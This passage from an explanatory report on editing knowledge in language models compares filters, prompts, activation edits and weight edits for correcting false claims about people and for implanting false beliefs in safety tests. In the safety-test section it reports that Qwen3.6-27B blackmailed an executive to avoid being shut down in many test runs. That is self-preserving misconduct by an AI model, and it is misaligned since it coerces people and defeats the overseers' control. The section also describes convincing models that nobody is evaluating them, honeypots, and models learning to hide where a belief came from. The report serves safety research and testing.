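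Both complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Commission passed Schrems's complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and the case was still pending late that year. noyb lists Holmen's case as pending more than 18 months after it was filed.

Either case could end without a ruling. A different complaint against OpenAI, which came through the Dutch authority, was settled and withdrawn, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2026).

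OpenAI could respond to a complaint like Holmen's in four ways:

- **A filter** could block any answer that contains his name. This would stop the accusation at once, but it would also block true statements about him and could affect other people with the same name. A narrower filter could use a second model to check answers about him for claims of a crime.
- **Text in the prompt** could tell the model what it may say about him. Web search has a similar effect because it adds current pages to the prompt. But the false story could return if the search finds nothing or doesn't run. The text should also avoid denying the murders, since the model might then repeat the accusation in order to deny it.
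- **An activation edit** could steer answers about him towards a statement that the model has no information. If the scope detector missed a question, the model would answer as before. SAKE and MEGA were tested on replacing one answer with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome", which is easier to specify than admitting ignorance.
- **A weight edit** would come closest to noyb's request. It would work with web search switched off and in any product that uses the edited model. It could also damage other answers, especially if OpenAI had to make thousands of such edits.

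Methods like ROME also need a new object to write, which is a problem here. For Schrems, this could be his real date of birth, but noyb objected partly because ChatGPT guessed instead of responding that it didn't have the data. Holmen's case is even harder because the model may never have stored the story, but invented it while answering. Replacing one false claim would then not prevent the model from inventing another. Training the model to decline questions about people it has little information about would address the cause more directly than editing a fact.

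For a hosted service, retrieved text with a narrow filter as a backup therefore seems most practical, although benchmark results are only indirect evidence for cases like these. This approach would not meet noyb's objection that the false information is still in the system. It is a legal question whether the GDPR requires removing that information or only giving correct answers, and experiments on editing can't settle it.

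### An urgent correction while a lasting one is prepared

An urgent correction has to be quick to make and easy to remove. Retrieved text suits this best because an operator can add a sentence without preparing a map or changing the model file. If the wrong answer could cause serious harm, the operator can block it first and replace the block with retrieved text once somebody has checked the wording.

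Testing an edited model on unrelated questions takes much longer than computing the weight edit. In measurements by He and colleagues, computing an edit took about 16 seconds per fact with AlphaEdit and 4 seconds with GRACE. An operator who skips the tests may not notice that an edit has corrected one false answer but introduced several others.

An operator may add a correct statement to the retrieval store as a stopgap before editing the weights. If the store is still on when the operator tests the edit, the model may answer correctly from the prompt even though the edit failed. The operator should therefore test the new weights with the stored statement switched off. If the operator plans to keep both for a while, a second test with both in place would show whether they conflict.

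The stopgap also needs an owner and a review date. Holmen's complaint has been pending for over 18 months, so a correction meant to last until a case is resolved could be in use for years.

### A correction that travels with released weights

The case for weight edits is strongest when a developer releases a model for others to run. People who download it don't receive the developer's system prompt, retrieval store or serving code. Some will run it offline or with software the developer has never seen. A correction in the weights works in all these settings, and users don't have to install or switch on anything.

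Methods like ROME and AlphaEdit also add no computation when the model answers a question. This is a clear advantage over retrieval, but not over every activation edit. He and colleagues measured nearly the same inference time with ROME (1.64 seconds) as with the activation edit GRACE (1.65 seconds).

For a small number of facts, AlphaEdit is a reasonable starting point if the developer tunes and tests it on the model being edited. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit's scores were all zero after the full sequence of edits, which He et al. attribute to settings that AlphaEdit's creators had chosen for Llama 3.

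For a correction with many consequences, training on synthetic documents may work better. Grafting also makes the correction easier to maintain, because a developer could train it once on the base model and add it to each later version built on that model. Nutter and colleagues tested grafting on OLMo-3 checkpoints from every stage of training. Weight changes learned before post-training did less damage than those learned later, whether they were added after supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. However, the experiments used false facts and hidden behaviours, not corrections.

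Before release, the developer should test the edit on a quantized copy of the model and on a copy fine-tuned on typical user data, since either step can weaken it. If the correction concerns a private person, the developer also has to consider that anyone with the weights from before and after the edit may be able to work out whose information changed.

### A false belief for a safety test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. One way to find out is to make it believe that it is in real use. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, list several safety uses of implanted beliefs in earlier research:

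- Researchers have tried to convince models that nobody is evaluating them.
- They have built model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models, and used them to check whether auditing methods can find the flaws.
- They have set up honeypots, situations that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave.
- They have replaced dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

For such a test to be informative, the model has to act on the false belief and keep it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared prompts, AlphaEdit and SDF by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 (70B), one at a time. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged, and AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Models trained with SDF usually used the facts and kept them when challenged, except when the facts contradicted basic knowledge,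 such as the law of gravity.

SDF requires a new training run for each set of beliefs. It can also make a model treat unrelated fictional things as real, which makes test results harder to interpret. Nutter and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained to lie about one subject and then lies about others. Researchers could not tell whether the lying had spread by itself or was a side effect of SDF.

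Sutradhar and Roger combine a weight change with a prompt to avoid retraining the model for each new fact. They generate documents about many false facts and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. After training on these, the model should believe any new fact in the tag. They also include documents about true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data also contains ordinary conversations in which the tag is absent, empty or irrelevant.

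A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. After two objections from the user, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, versus under 1% for the original model. Ordinary SDF was more robust to objections but did more damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

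Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the hidden states. They decoded the states into words and counted how many of the ten most likely words meant something like "false" or "wrong". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. After training, the average was 0.01 for both.

The method worked less well in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model acted on about 90% of the facts, but it managed to do so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. An extra round of reinforcement learning discouraged the smaller models from citing the prompt, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this could teach a model to hide the source without making it believe the fact.

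They then tried the method in an alignment test, in which Qwen3.6-27B managed a company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. A statement that the scenario was real made no clear difference. The model blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the ordinary system prompt and 13 with no statement. It rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion for the false belief to remove.

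The training itself had a much larger effect. The original model used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained model in 33. A researcher who tested only the trained model would have greatly underestimated how often the original used blackmail. Any test with an implanted belief therefore needs a control model given similar training without the belief.

An ordinary prompt is worth trying first, because Sutradhar and Roger found that small models often already acted as if they believed a honeypot's system prompt. SDF is worth the effort when the belief has to survive scrutiny or when other teams need a copy of the flawed model to audit. Sutradhar and Roger consider their own method a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed models.

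### Limiting access to hazardous knowledge

A model that stops giving a hazardous answer after an activation or weight edit may still contain the information. Slocum and colleagues found that models under pressure often abandoned beliefs implanted by prompts or AlphaEdit, which suggests that the original knowledge was still available. They tested ordinary facts, so their results are only indirect evidence about hazardous information.

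### Trying an edit before making it permanent

A developer can test a change as an activation edit before writing it into the weights. ROME is well suited to this because its first step already finds a vector $v$ that makes the model give the new answer when $v$ replaces a feed-forward block's output.

1. The developer replaces the block's output with $v$ while the model runs, then tests the edited question, its consequences and other facts about the same subject. If an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome also changes the tower's height, the vector is at fault. The developer can discard it without having touched the model file.
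2. The developer writes the edit into a copy of the weights and repeats the tests, adding questions about other subjects. The edited key still produces $v$, so new errors must come from the edit's effect on other keys. A paraphrase may receive too little of the shift, or the Louvre too much.
3. The developer tests the copy's general abilities and checks that the edit survives quantization and fine-tuning. If it passes, the developer releases the copy and keeps the original file.

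These steps separate two causes of failure that a test of the finished edit would mix together. The steps follow from how ROME works, but nobody appears to have tested them as a release procedure.

If the developer can convert an activation edit exactly into a weight change, the trial results also apply to the permanent edit, apart from rounding errors. For a SAKE map or a retrieved sentence, the developer generally has to make the permanent change by another method and repeat every test.
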